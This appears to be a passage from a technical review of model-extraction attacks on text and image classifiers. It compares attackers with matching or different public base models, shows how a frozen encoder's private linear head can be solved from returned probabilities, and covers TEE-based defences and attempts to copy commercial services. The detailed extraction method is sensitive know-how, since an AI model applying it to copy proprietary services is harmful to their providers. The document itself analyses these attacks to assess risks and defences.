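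The choice between two similar base models may matter little for this kind of task. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, a reproduction study from September 2026, copies of hate-speech detectors again agreed closely with the detectors they imitated, and BERT and RoBERTa copies performed about equally well overall. The original study had found RoBERTa copies better, but the reproduction found this on only one of its two datasets. The paper attributes the variation partly to unstable training, which is a reason to distrust small differences between bases measured in a single run.

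### Image classifiers built with adapters

Compared with these results, the losses in *StolenLoRA* are enormous. Its victims are image classifiers, each built by adding a low-rank adapter to the same public network, ViT-Base. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves each original weight matrix *W* unchanged and trains a small correction:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

In ViT-Base, which has width 768, a 768-by-768 matrix *W* holds 589,824 numbers. At the paper's rank of 4, *B* is 768 by 4 and *A* is 4 by 768, so together they hold 6,144. An attacker with the same base model only has to imitate the effect of these small corrections, while one with a different base must also make up for every difference between the two networks.

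The paper compares both situations at 10,000 queries. KnockoffNets, an older method, queries the victim with photographs from a collection of 3 million web images. The paper's method generates images of the victim's classes from their names and queries the victim with those that are difficult for the copy. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Victim | Older method, same base | Older method, different base | New method, same base | New method, different base |
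|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBS200 (birds) | 88.09 | 70.95 | 6.77 | 73.23 | 50.14 |
| Caltech256 (objects) | 94.47 | 85.69 | 41.34 | 89.30 | 65.01 |
| Indoor67 (rooms) | 85.52 | 79.18 | 41.79 | 82.61 | 65.07 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 91.07 | 82.53 | 14.47 | 80.57 | 44.53 |
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 98.66 | 76.24 | 14.16 | 87.46 | 61.16 |

With the new method, copies scored 18 to 36 points lower when their base differed from the victim's. The best cross-base result of any method was 50.14%, on the bird task. The highest success rate (the copy's accuracy divided by the victim's) with a different base is 76.09%. The abstract gives a success rate of up to 96.60% "even in cross-backbone scenarios", but that figure comes from a copy with the same base as its victim.

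The choice of second base most likely explains the conflict with the text results. The victims' ViT-Base was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, whose images are labelled with roughly 21,000 categories. The cross-base attacker's ViT-Base was pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet-1k, without labels, by reconstructing hidden parts of images. Pretraining on thousands of labelled categories probably gives a network features that already separate species and dishes, while reconstruction may not. *StolenLoRA* does not report the second base's accuracy when trained on the real labels for these tasks, or results with the two bases swapped. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a different base from the effect of a weaker one, and the BERT grid has much the same problem.

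A weak base model is harder to overcome when the attacker trains only an adapter. In the BERT studies, the attacker fine-tuned every weight, so even an unsuitable encoder could change a great deal. The attackers in *StolenLoRA* trained only a rank-4 adapter, with the same settings for both bases. A real attacker could fine-tune the whole network, but the paper does not test whether that would close the gap between the two bases.

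The number of classes probably matters too. On average, 112,000 queries give about 28,000 for each of AG News's four classes, while 10,000 queries give 50 for each of 200 bird species. But the number of classes can't explain everything, because Caltech256 has the most categories of the five and lost less than Food101 did. How similar the classes are may matter more, since telling two dishes apart takes finer features than telling a bicycle from a piano.

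The choice of query images made a large difference when the bases differed. *StolenLoRA* also has a simpler version that generates images of the right classes and sends them to the victim without selecting among them. On the bird task, this version reached 75.35% with the same base, 4.4 points above the older method, and 45.70% with a different base, 39 points above the older method. This resembles what Dai and colleagues found for hate speech. An attacker can learn a lot from unrelated material if it has the victim's base, but needs material close to the task if it has a different one.

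The experimenters also compared a victim with a copy that had a different base model but was trained on the same training set. Their predictions differed more on unrelated web images than on the task's test images. The experimenters attribute this divergence to the different bases. That may be part of the cause, but they did not plot a same-base copy for comparison, and the five SQuAD victims that started from identical BERT-large weights also diverged far more on nonsense than on real questions.

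These studies do not show that a text classifier built with adapters would resist an attacker with a different base model as well as the image classifiers did. The text studies fully fine-tuned both the victim and the attacker's copy, and the image study used a second base model of unknown quality. An experiment with an adapter-trained text classifier and two equally strong public encoders would settle much of the disagreement.

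### Whether hiding the base helps

Krishna et al. and He et al. both point out that an attacker may not know the victim's architecture. Their experiments compare attackers who have the right model with attackers who have the wrong one, which shows how much knowing the architecture helps, but neither paper measures how easily an attacker could find it out.

Keeping the base model of a fully fine-tuned text classifier secret does little to stop a competitor from making an accurate copy, because the competitor can start from the strongest public model available. Secrecy helps more against an attacker who wants to fool the victim, since altered texts made with a copy worked noticeably less often when the copy had a different base model. Secrecy could matter far more for a service that keeps its encoder frozen, because an attacker who knows the encoder may be able to calculate the private head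 exactly.

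## When the public encoder is left frozen: solving for the private layer

When a provider leaves the encoder frozen, an attacker who knows which public encoder it is can run it to get the exact inputs to the private head. They can then calculate the head from the service's answers instead of training a copy. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, derived this calculation and tested it on BERT classifiers. They also tested it on services with a fine-tuned encoder, the kind that Krishna and colleagues copied by training.

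### The head as a set of linear equations

The encoder turns an input into a vector *y*, also called its embedding, with *n* entries (768 for BERT-base). The head gives each class *i* a logit, which is a weighted sum of those entries plus a constant called the bias:

*z*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ · *y* + *b*ᵢ

The API returns probabilities, and the logarithm of a softmax probability is

log *p*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ − log Σₖ *e*^*z*ₖ

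The attacker doesn't know the last term, but it is the same for every class. Subtracting the log-probability of class 1 from that of class *i* removes it:

log *p*ᵢ − log *p*₁ = (*a*ᵢ − *a*₁) · *y* + (*b*ᵢ − *b*₁)

The API supplies the left side and the public encoder supplies *y*. For each class after the first, the unknowns are *n* weight differences and one bias difference. Each query gives one equation for each of these classes, so *n* + 1 queries are enough for any number of classes, as long as the equations for each class are linearly independent.

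A small example has two classes, positive and negative, and embeddings of two numbers. The log-ratio is the log-probability of "positive" minus that of "negative", *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weight differences, and *b* is the bias difference.

| Embedding | Probability of "positive" | Log-ratio | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 92.4% | 2.5 | *w*₁ + *b* = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 37.8% | −0.5 | *w*₂ + *b* = −0.5 |
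| (1, 1) | 81.8% | 1.5 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* = 1.5 |

Adding the first two equations gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* = 2, and subtracting the third leaves *b* = 0.5. The weights are therefore (2, −1). The attacker can now predict the service's answer to any input without querying it. For an embedding of (3, 2), the log-ratio is 6 − 2 + 0.5 = 4.5, which gives a 98.9% probability of "positive".

The three equations determine the head only because the three embeddings do not lie on one line. If the third had been (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the other two, its log-ratio would have been 1.0, the average of theirs, and the attacker would have learned nothing new from it. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues prove that vectors drawn uniformly at random from a cube are linearly independent with probability 1. BERT's embeddings don't follow that distribution, so the evidence that they vary enough to determine the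 head comes from the experiments.

The calculation recovers only the differences between the rows of the head, because adding the same numbers to every row shifts all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A two-class head on BERT-base has 1,538 parameters, but its probabilities depend on only 769 differences.

A linear head with softmax is a logistic regression on BERT's embeddings. Tramèr and colleagues had solved for the parameters of such models in 2016, but their attacker chose the input features, and earlier algebraic attacks on neural networks also relied on choosing a layer's inputs. That is difficult with BERT because it is hard to write a sentence that has a chosen embedding, such as (1, 0, 0, …). Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues showed that the attacker only needs to know the embeddings. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini and colleagues,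 2024) later used linear algebra to recover the final projection layer of black-box language models.

### What the calculation requires

Solving these equations recovers the head in one step only if the head is linear, which rules out heads like the recurrent network that Devlin and colleagues put on frozen BERT.

The service must also return probabilities with enough precision. If the service in the small example rounded to whole percentages, the attacker would see 92%, 38% and 82% and calculate weights of 2.01 and −0.93 and a bias of 0.44. Those values are close, but errors can grow much larger with 769 unknowns if some embeddings are nearly alike. Even a computer's ordinary rounding can make the exact solution unstable. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues therefore usually sent more than *n* + 1 queries and used least squares to find the head that came closest to satisfying all the equations.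 They expected that rounding or perturbing the probabilities could work as a defence but did not test it.

If the API returns only a hard label, the attacker no longer gets an equation from each query and learns only whether *w* · *y* + *b* is above or below zero. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues did not test this case. If it required up to 100 times as many queries, as it did with Tramèr and colleagues' small models, the attacker would need up to about 77,000 queries instead of 769, which is roughly what the 2019 attack on SST-2 used.

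Finally, the attacker must be able to compute the embeddings. This requires the right encoder but not necessarily downloadable weights, since an attacker could buy embeddings from the same commercial service that the provider uses. Keeping the encoder's name secret may not protect a frozen service for long. An attacker with a few more answers than unknowns can test each candidate encoder, because the right one satisfies all the equations almost exactly, while a wrong one generally leaves large errors. This follows from the algebra, though Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues did not try it. When an attacker trains a copy, a mismatched base lowers the copy's agreement somewhat, but here it makes the calculation fail, and the attacker can tell that it has failed.

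### The test on frozen BERT

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues attacked SST-2 and MNLI classifiers built on BERT-base and on BERT-small, which has 4 layers and 512-dimensional embeddings. In the runs below, they queried each classifier with inputs from its task's test set.

| Task | Encoder | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT-base | 769 | 75% | 100% |
| SST-2 | BERT-small | 513 | 70% | 100% |
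| MNLI | BERT-base | 1,024 | 43% | 100% |
| MNLI | BERT-small | 1,536 | 45% | 100% |

The two MNLI query counts are probably swapped. The paper labels both as twice the embedding size, which would be 1,536 for BERT-base and 1,024 for BERT-small, and its introduction gives 1,536 for BERT-base. A swap wouldn't affect the conclusion, because both numbers are above the minimum for either encoder.

Because the attacker has the victim's exact encoder and an equivalent head, the copy should match the victim on every input, including nonsense, up to small numerical errors. The trained SQuAD copies from 2019 fell far short of this functional equivalence. The attack also took 769 queries on SST-2, about 88 times fewer than the 67,349 used for the trained copy at 1x. The saving comes entirely from knowing the encoder, because the attacker needs its embeddings to set up the equations.

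The comparison makes the calculation look better than it should, though, because its victims were much less accurate. Krishna and colleagues copied a fine-tuned BERT-large that scored 93.1%. The frozen SST-2 victim got a quarter of its sentences wrong, and the frozen MNLI victims were only about ten points better than guessing. It would be rare for a provider to sell, or an attacker to want, a classifier this inaccurate.

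Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues may have made these victims weaker than necessary by training the heads for three passes over the data with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and one this small is typical for adjusting pretrained weights without damaging them. A new head on fixed embeddings can usually be trained with much larger steps, so 75% and 43% may not be the best that a linear head on frozen BERT could achieve.

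### How fine-tuning breaks the equations

When the provider also fine-tunes the encoder, its embedding of an input becomes *y* + *δ*, where *y* is the public embedding and *δ* is the change that fine-tuning caused. For two classes, the equation becomes

log-ratio = *w* · *y* + *b* + *w* · *δ*

The attacker can't calculate the last term, which varies by input, so solving for *w* and *b* as though it were zero gives the wrong head. Even the correct head wouldn't reproduce the victim, because the attacker would attach it to the public encoder, and the copy would lack *δ* on every new input.

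The encoder's learning rate controls how large *δ* becomes. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues kept the head's learning rate at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and varied the encoder's from zero (frozen) up to the same value. As the encoder's learning rate rose, the victims became more accurate and their agreement with the copies fell from 100%. The copies' accuracy rose slightly and then fell, probably because a barely tuned encoder improves the victim's answers while the public embeddings are still a good approximation. The table shows the results at the highest learning rate.

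| Task | Encoder | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT-base | 1,821 | 91% | 83% |
| SST-2 | BERT-small | 1,821 | 87% | 79% |
| MNLI | BERT-base | 3,456 | 83% | 44% |
| MNLI | BERT-small | 3,584 | 77% | 44% |

Fine-tuning raised BERT-base's accuracy by 16 points on SST-2 and by 40 on MNLI, and the calculation failed much more badly on MNLI. These results are probably connected. Public BERT embeddings already separate many positive sentences from negative ones, so a linear head on them can imitate a good sentiment classifier fairly well. But they seem to contain little that helps a linear head decide whether one sentence follows from another. The MNLI victim with a frozen encoder scored only 43% after training on real labels, so a copy built the same way is unlikely to do much better, however many queries the attacker sends.

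When the provider has fine-tuned the encoder, solving for the head directly doesn't save queries compared with training a copy. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues describe the direct method's agreement on SST-2 as about ten points below that of the 2019 attack, for an order of magnitude fewer queries (1,821 against 67,349). But their later experiments show that training also works with few queries on SST-2. A BERT-base copy trained on the answers to 1,536 Wikipedia queries agreed with its victim on 91.6% of sentences, while the direct method reached 81% with the same number of real film-review sentences. The victims were not identical, but the gap is large.

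### Real sentences or random strings

In a separate test on the fine-tuned victim models, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues compared real task inputs with random strings as queries. Every attack used twice as many queries as the embedding has dimensions. The figures measure each copy's agreement with the victim.

| Victim | Real queries, real test inputs | Real queries, random test inputs | Random queries, real test inputs | Random queries, random test inputs |
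|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT-base | 81% | 89% | 63% | 90% |
| SST-2, BERT-small | 74% | 76% | 67% | 86% |
| MNLI, BERT-base | 41% | 21% | 36% | 74% |
| MNLI, BERT-small | 48% | 39% | 33% | 88% |

Real queries gave better copies on real inputs in all four cases. These copies agreed with the victim about equally well on real and random inputs only for SST-2, though Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues conclude that this holds generally. On MNLI with BERT-base, agreement was 41% on real pairs and 21% on random ones. The high scores in the last column are also weak evidence of a good copy, because a victim may give most random inputs the same label, and a copy can match it by doing the same.

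If the encoder is frozen, the attacker needs only 769 varied inputs for BERT-base, and they can all be ordinary film reviews. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues argue that a provider couldn't distinguish these queries from legitimate use by their number or content. This argument is convincing for a frozen encoder but matters less for a fine-tuned one, because solving for the private layer with so few queries then produces a poor copy.

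### Training first, then solving for the head

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also combined the two methods. They first trained a copy on the victim's probabilities, as in the 2019 attack, so that its encoder came closer to the victim's than the public one. They then discarded the copy's head, computed embeddings with its encoder and solved for a new head using the same answers, which required no further queries.

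The experiments covered SST-2, MNLI and AG News with six base models, and the attacker always had the same base model as the victim. The queries were Wikipedia text. The smaller query budget was 1,536 (1,024 for BERT-small), and the larger was a tenth of the victim's training set: 6,734 queries for SST-2, 39,270 for MNLI and 12,000 for AG News. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six base models.

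| Task | Victims | Training alone, small budget | Combined, small budget | Training alone, larger budget | Combined, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.0 | 84.0 | 84.8 | 88.0 | 88.5 |
| MNLI | 83.9 | 34.9 | 35.1 | 62.3 | 63.6 |
| AG News | 94.9 | 87.7 | 85.1 | 89.6 | 90.0 |

With the larger budget, the combined method raised both accuracy and agreement by an average of 0.7 points. The biggest gain was on MNLI with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, where accuracy rose by 3 points and agreement by 4. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues count 17 wins in accuracy out of 18, but one of those is a tie to three decimal places, and two others, both on SST-2, are differences of 0.1 points, equivalent to one sentence classified differently. For BERT-base, the combined method lowered agreement on SST-2 and both measures on MNLI. The combined method helps fairly consistently across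 models, but too little to change a provider's assessment of the risk.

The gain is small because the solver replaces a head that training has already made good. Training minimises cross-entropy and penalises large weights, while least squares fits the log-ratios directly. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues expected larger gains from better trained copies and bigger budgets, because the solver works better when the copy's encoder is closer to the victim's.

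With the small budget, training alone was more accurate in 10 of the 18 cases, the combined method in 7, and one was a tie. Some of the combined method's losses were large, such as on AG News, where replacing the head of a RoBERTa copy cut its accuracy from 90.1% to 81.1%. The copy's encoder was probably still too different from the victim's, and with only about two equations per unknown, the solver fitted many of the resulting errors.

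On MNLI, neither method produced a useful copy with the small budget. All the copies scored between 32.0% and 37.5%, and guessing gives about 33%. With 39,270 queries, copies built on five of the six base models scored between 61% and 73%, while those built on ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, reached only 41%. On SST-2, 1,536 queries were enough for a BERT-base copy to score 87.3%. A known public base therefore saves far more queries on some tasks than on others.

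### Devices that ship the public encoder

The calculation is especially relevant to products that run on the customer's own phone or computer, where the owner can read any weights in ordinary memory. A provider can hide part of the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of the processor that the owner is not supposed to be able to inspect. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that running a whole network inside a TEE can make it about 50 times slower. Designers therefore put a small part of the network in the TEE and run the rest on the graphics chip.

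Zhang and colleagues tested five designs of this kind, mostly on image classifiers. In one, DarkneTZ, they hid only the final classification layer. The attacker copied the exposed layers, filled in the hidden one from the public model, and trained the result on labels from queries numbering less than 1% of the victim's training set. For a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, this copy reached 87.6% accuracy, compared with 95.9% when the whole model was exposed. An attacker with the same queries and the public model, but none of the victim's weights, reached 19.9%.

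The linear equations help explain why hiding only the head protects a model so poorly. Freezing the encoder matters because it lets the attacker compute the head's exact inputs. A device that exposes a fine-tuned encoder also lets the attacker do this, and fine-tuning makes the classifier accurate enough to be worth copying. If the device returned precise probabilities, its owner could solve for a linear head with as few queries as in the frozen case. Returning only labels prevents this direct solution, but the DarkneTZ result shows that training on labels can still recover most of the accuracy.

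Zhang and colleagues assumed that devices return only labels. They checked 24 popular Android apps covering eight tasks, and all of them returned only labels. This makes the exact calculation less of a threat to apps like these than to a cloud service that returns confidence scores.

Their own design, TEESlice, starts with a public network and never trains it on private data. It adds small private layers, or slices, at several points in the network and keeps them in the TEE. The GPU runs the public layers and receives only encrypted intermediate values. The slices feed into later non-linear layers, so the service's output isn't a linear function of their weights and the equations above don't apply. The remaining threat is an attacker who queries the device and trains a copy.

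### How weak the query-only attacker really is

Researchers who study these designs judge a defence by how close an attack comes to the score of this query-only attacker. The next table shows that baseline for text classifiers, using results from Zhang and colleagues and from *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026). In both studies the attacker knows the public base and has task data equal to at most about 1% of the victim's training set. MRPC asks whether two sentences mean the same, RTE is a small inference task, and QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Qwen2.5 is a family of open language models.

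| Study | Public base | Task | Query-only copy | Fully exposed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | BART | SST-2 | 50.9% | 92.6% |
| | | MRPC | 68.9% | 85.1% |
| | | RTE | 48.4% | 66.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | BERT-base | SST-2 | 58.2% | 93.2% |
| | | MNLI | 45.8% | 84.7% |
| | | QNLI | 63.5% | 90.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SST-2 | 51.2% | 94.1% |
| | | MNLI | 66.4% | 84.4% |
| | | QNLI | 62.1% | 92.0% |
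| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SST-2 | 69.5% | 96.7% |
| | | MNLI | 72.4% | 91.4% |
| | | QNLI | 67.6% | 93.8% |

The SST-2 baselines are implausibly low. An attacker with 1% of that training set has about 670 examples, yet Dai and colleagues averaged 81.0% accuracy with 201 selected Wikipedia sentences and hard labels. The copy of the BART classifier scored 50.9%, no better than guessing, and the attack on TEESlice scored exactly the same, which suggests that both copies gave nearly every sentence the same answer. It is also odd that the smaller Qwen model learned more on MNLI than on the easier SST-2. The 1% rule gives an MNLI attacker almost six times as many examples, so the SST-2 copies may have stopped training too early, as may have happened to He and colleagues' blog copies.

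Zhou and colleagues call their baseline an "empirical reference" and not a formal limit, and they ran each setting with a single random seed. Both sets of numbers are best read as empirical references for how much worse the attacker does without the victim's weights under one training recipe. A provider would be badly wrong to treat 51% or 58% as the most that an attacker can achieve with a few hundred queries.

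The strength of the public base also appears to matter. Averaged over the three tasks, the query-only copies in Zhou and colleagues' study scored 55.8% with BERT-base, 59.9% with the smaller Qwen model and 69.8% with the larger one. The pattern is uneven and comes from single runs, but it fits the results on mismatched bases.

Zhang and colleagues report that attacks on TEESlice do no better than the query-only baseline in a test that varied the number of queries from 50 to 30,000. However, *TEESlice* (2024), an extended version of their study, reports that at their standard small budget the attack's accuracy averaged 1.32 times the baseline's over 20 image cases. On one ten-class task it reached 31.4%, compared with 19.9% for the baseline. The copy is still far too weak to replace the victim, and part of the difference may come from starting with a different network design rather than from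 anything the device leaked.

### Scrambled weights and secret adapters

Some designs fine-tune the whole model and then scramble the weights before sending them to the graphics chip. The published schemes that Zhou and colleagues studied reorder the columns of each weight matrix, rescale them, or add a mask with a simple structure. Only the TEE holds the information needed to undo the changes. Zhou and colleagues found that a public base undermines these schemes too. Fine-tuning leaves the direction of each column close to its public counterpart, so an attacker can match scrambled columns to public ones and then repair the rest with a little training. Across ten pairs of models and tasks, their copies averaged 90.0% to 90.6% accuracy, depending on the scheme, compared with 91.1% for the fully exposed models and 62.5% for the query-only copies. Their own scheme reduced the attack to the query-only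 level, but they did not test it against an attack adapted to it.

Other designs keep a small adapter secret. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that their approach would extend to low-rank adapters on large language models, where the private part can be up to 10,000 times smaller than the whole model. The design in *SecureInfer* (2025) protects adapter layers inside the TEE and assumes that an attacker can see the model's logits, which contain much more information than a label. The scheme in *LoREnc* (2026) encrypts parts of the base model along with the adapters and keeps the keys in secure hardware. Its stated aim is to resist known weight-extraction methods in practice, without a formal guarantee.

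An adapter is harder to solve for than a head because its corrections pass through the non-linear layers above it. There are also more numbers to find. The correction to a single matrix in *StolenLoRA* has eight times as many as the attacker must find for a two-way BERT-base head. But an attacker doesn't need the exact numbers to get a working classifier, and attackers with the victim's base model did well without them in that study.

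### Whether a frozen encoder is good enough to sell

How much the exact calculation matters today depends on how accurate a linear head on a frozen encoder can be. The evidence from older models is mixed. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' victim models with frozen encoders had poor accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that eNNclave, an image-model design that combines a public network with a private last layer, lost 34% of accuracy on average. On the same tasks, TEESlice, which can adjust the computation at several depths, lost an average of 0.34% once they excluded AlexNet, which TEESlice outperformed. A few small private layers further down the network were enough for those image tasks, but a private final layer alone was not.

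These results may not hold for newer text encoders, which developers often train to produce embeddings that are useful without further tuning. A linear head on one of these encoders may be accurate enough to sell for tasks like sorting messages by topic. None of the studies above tested such a head, so we can't tell from them how common sellable classifiers with frozen encoders are.

A provider can test whether freezing the public encoder works well enough for their task by training a linear head on it and comparing the result with a fully fine-tuned model. If the frozen version is nearly as good, an attacker who knows the encoder and receives precise probabilities can copy the product almost exactly with about as many queries as the embedding has entries. If the fine-tuned version is much better, the attacker has to train a copy, and the budget curves from the earlier experiments give a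 better estimate of the cost.

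## Commercial services: prices and attempts to copy them

In nearly all the experiments so far, the researchers trained the victim models themselves and paid nothing for queries. Evidence from outside the laboratory consists of price estimates, a few attempts to copy commercial services, and disputes over copying large language models.

### What the queries would have cost

Krishna and colleagues estimated the cost of their query sets with Google's 2019 cloud price calculator. The table lists each estimate alongside how far the Wikipedia copy fell short of its victim.

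| Task | Query budget | Estimated cost | Copy's gap to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1x | $62.35 | 1.7 points |
| MNLI | 1x | $387.82 | 8.0 points |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 1x | $115.01 | 4.5 points of F1 |
| BoolQ | 1x | $5.42 | 9.3 points |
| BoolQ | 50x | $516.05 | 3.4 points |

Only the SST-2 cost estimate uses the price of a service that did the same task. Google sold sentiment analysis but had no inference or question-answering service, so Krishna and colleagues extrapolated from its prices for sentiment analysis and entity analysis, which picks out names in text. They thought this reasonable because the victim models, each BERT-large plus a single layer, would need similar amounts of computing. But a company with a rare and valuable classifier could charge far more than its computing costs.

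Google bills in units of 1,000 characters, so a text longer than that counts as more than one unit. The SQuAD estimate corresponds to about 120,000 units for 87,599 queries. Krishna and colleagues measured text lengths in the original datasets, so an attacker who sent longer or shorter texts would pay a different amount.

They also note that many providers give away a small number of queries, that an attacker could open several accounts, and that some services are free to anyone who visits a web page. Prices also vary with the provider's infrastructure and business model. They therefore ask readers to focus on how low the costs are and not on the exact figures. For comparison, they used Google's actual prices for two harder tasks: $2,000 for a million translations of 100 characters each, and $430.56 for transcribing 300 hours of recorded conversation.

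The estimates cover only the queries, not the computing needed to train the copy or the cost of trying several query recipes. Krishna and colleagues say their most expensive attack cost around $500, but that figure leaves out the largest budgets in their sweep. For example, the 10x attack on MNLI would cost about $2,460 at Google's current rates.

He and colleagues made similar estimates for their review and topic classifiers. At Google's prices, the 1x attacks would cost between $7.1 for the blog classifier and $520 for the Yelp classifier. At IBM's prices, they would cost three times as much, from $21.3 to $1,560. These totals assume $1 per thousand queries for Google and $3 for IBM, and don't account for free units or long texts. Google's first 5,000 units each month are free, so the blog attack would have cost about $2.10 at the sentiment rate.

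Neither study queried a paid service, so the figures do not show that anyone copied a commercial product for that amount.

The prices have barely changed. Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language pricing* still lists sentiment analysis as free for the first 5,000 units in a month and $1.00 after that, up to a million units. O'Reilly, a technical publisher, reproduces an older price table that spells out the basis, which is $1.00 per 1,000 units. The SST-2 attack would therefore cost

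(67,349 − 5,000) × $1.00 ÷ 1,000 = $62.35

which is the 2019 estimate to the cent. Topic classification has its own rate, with 30,000 free units and then $2.00 per 1,000. At that rate, the 112,000 queries to the AG News classifier would cost $164 instead of $112, and the blog attack would be free, provided every text fits in one unit. A news article of 4,200 characters would count as five.

### Copies of translation services

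Few researchers have tried to copy a real service. *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models* (2023), which studies how to copy models that write code, calls commercial services "quite challenging" to copy. It notes that earlier work mostly simulated the attack and gave the attacker some prior knowledge, such as the victim's architecture or the distribution of its data.

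One exception is *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, in which Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied the English-to-German services of Google, Bing and the translation company Systran without knowing their architectures or training data. They sent each service about 4.5 million English sentences from a public translation dataset and trained a new network on the German it returned, without access to probabilities.

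They scored the results with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. The last column uses the service's own output as the reference, so it measures how closely the copy's translations match the service's.

| Service | News: service | News: copy | TED talks: service | TED talks: copy | Similarity of copy to service |
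|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 | 65.6 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 | 67.7 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 | 69.0 |

The copies scored at most 0.5 below the services on news and 0.9 below on talks. Wallace and colleagues also copied Google's Nepali-to-English service with about two million sentences. That copy scored 22.0, Google's service 22.1, and the best public system 15.1.

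These attackers had no equivalent of BERT to fine-tune on a smaller set of answers, and trained their copies of the commercial services on millions of real sentences and their translations. The result shows that someone with enough natural text can copy a service without a matching pretrained model, but it doesn't measure how many queries such a model would have saved.

The same study measured the effect of mismatch more directly in simulated tests. When victim and copy were both Transformers, the type of network that BERT uses, the victim scored 34.6 and the copy 34.4. A copy with a different design, a convolutional network, scored 34.2, but its similarity to the victim was 66.2, compared with 69.7 for the Transformer copy. Similarly, in the BERT results, a mismatched base lowered the copy's quality only a little but made it less faithful to the victim. The convolutional copy was still closer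 to its victim than two Transformers trained on the same data with different random seeds were to each other (62.1).

The copies also helped to fool the real services. Wallace and colleagues altered a few words of an English sentence so that their copy mistranslated a chosen word, then sent the altered sentence to the service. It caused the same error in 22% of cases on Google, 23% on Systran and 12% on Bing. They also tried altered sentences made with a network trained on the public dataset's own translations. These worked on Google less often, 8.8% of the time, so training on the service's answers made the attack on Google more effective than training on ordinary data.

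At official prices, the English-to-German queries would have cost $12,803 through Google or $6,000 with a Bing subscription. Wallace and colleagues also say that the data could cost "as little as $10", but that figure estimates the computing bill for collecting translations from a free web demo. The larger figures are better estimates of what a provider's paid API would charge for such an attack.

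### Copies of sentiment services

In the closest real-world counterpart to the SST-2 experiment, Xu, He and colleagues (2021, *Student Surpasses Teacher*) queried Google's and IBM's sentiment services with sentences from film reviews and, separately, from financial documents, then trained BERT on the returned scores. They assumed that the companies had used different data, designs and training methods, none of which they could see.

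The table gives accuracy in per cent on human-labelled test sentences, averaged over five runs for the copies.

| Text | Service queried | Service | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Google | 84.62 | 88.26 |
| | IBM | 87.26 | 89.17 |
| | Both | – | 89.75 |
| Financial documents | Google | 68.35 | 83.85 |
| | IBM | 58.73 | 85.01 |
| | Both | – | 89.82 |

Every copy was more accurate than the service it learned from. There were only 9,613 film sentences and 1,968 financial ones, so the queries cost $5 at Google for the film reviews and nothing in the other cases. Those counts equal the full size of the two datasets, including the test sentences needed to score the services. If the researchers used only the training portions to train the copies, the copies learned from 6,920 film answers and 1,413 financial ones.

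The services were built for general use, while the attacker trained on text from the domain where the copy would be tested. Xu and colleagues credit the improvement to this domain adaptation. BERT can learn the broad pattern in imperfect labels without repeating every error, particularly when the errors are scattered across many kinds of sentence. It still did better when trained on human labels, reaching 91.49% on the film reviews and 97.72% on the financial documents.

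The copies perform well but do not closely match the services' predictions. Xu and colleagues report accuracy rather than how often each copy agrees with the service, but the accuracy figures limit how high that agreement can be. On the financial sentences, the copy of IBM's service was 26 percentage points more accurate than the service itself, so the two must have disagreed on at least 26% of them. An attacker looking for IBM's specific mistakes would learn little from such a copy.

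Xu and colleagues couldn't tell whether either commercial service was built on BERT, or on any public model at all. In their simulated experiments, they knew that one victim model was built on BERT and the other on RoBERTa, both trained on long film reviews. BERT copies beat these victims by 8.7 and 8.8 points on the financial text. Matching the victim's base therefore gave no visible advantage, although the comparison isn't clean because the victims also differed in accuracy.

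Xu and colleagues also copied Google's and Bing's translation services, using legal texts and translations of the Koran. Each copy again beat the service it learned from, by 0.3 to 1.6 BLEU points. The legal queries cost $6,822 at Google and $3,396 at Bing. The copies started from mBART, a public network pretrained on many languages, which had worked better in preliminary tests than a Transformer without that pretraining. This suggests that a strong public base helps even when the attacker knows nothing about the victim's base, but the researchers give no figures for the comparison.

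### Large language models

More recent disputes concern models that write text, such as those behind chatbots. Zhao and colleagues' 2025 survey of attacks on large language models describes continuing allegations that some AI developers trained their own models on the outputs of commercial ones, and acknowledges that some of these claims are contested. It also cites findings that some models' answers, including their descriptions of their own identity, closely resemble those of leading commercial models. These similarities suggest copying but do not prove it, because a developer who collects text from the web will also pick up text that commercial models wrote and users posted.

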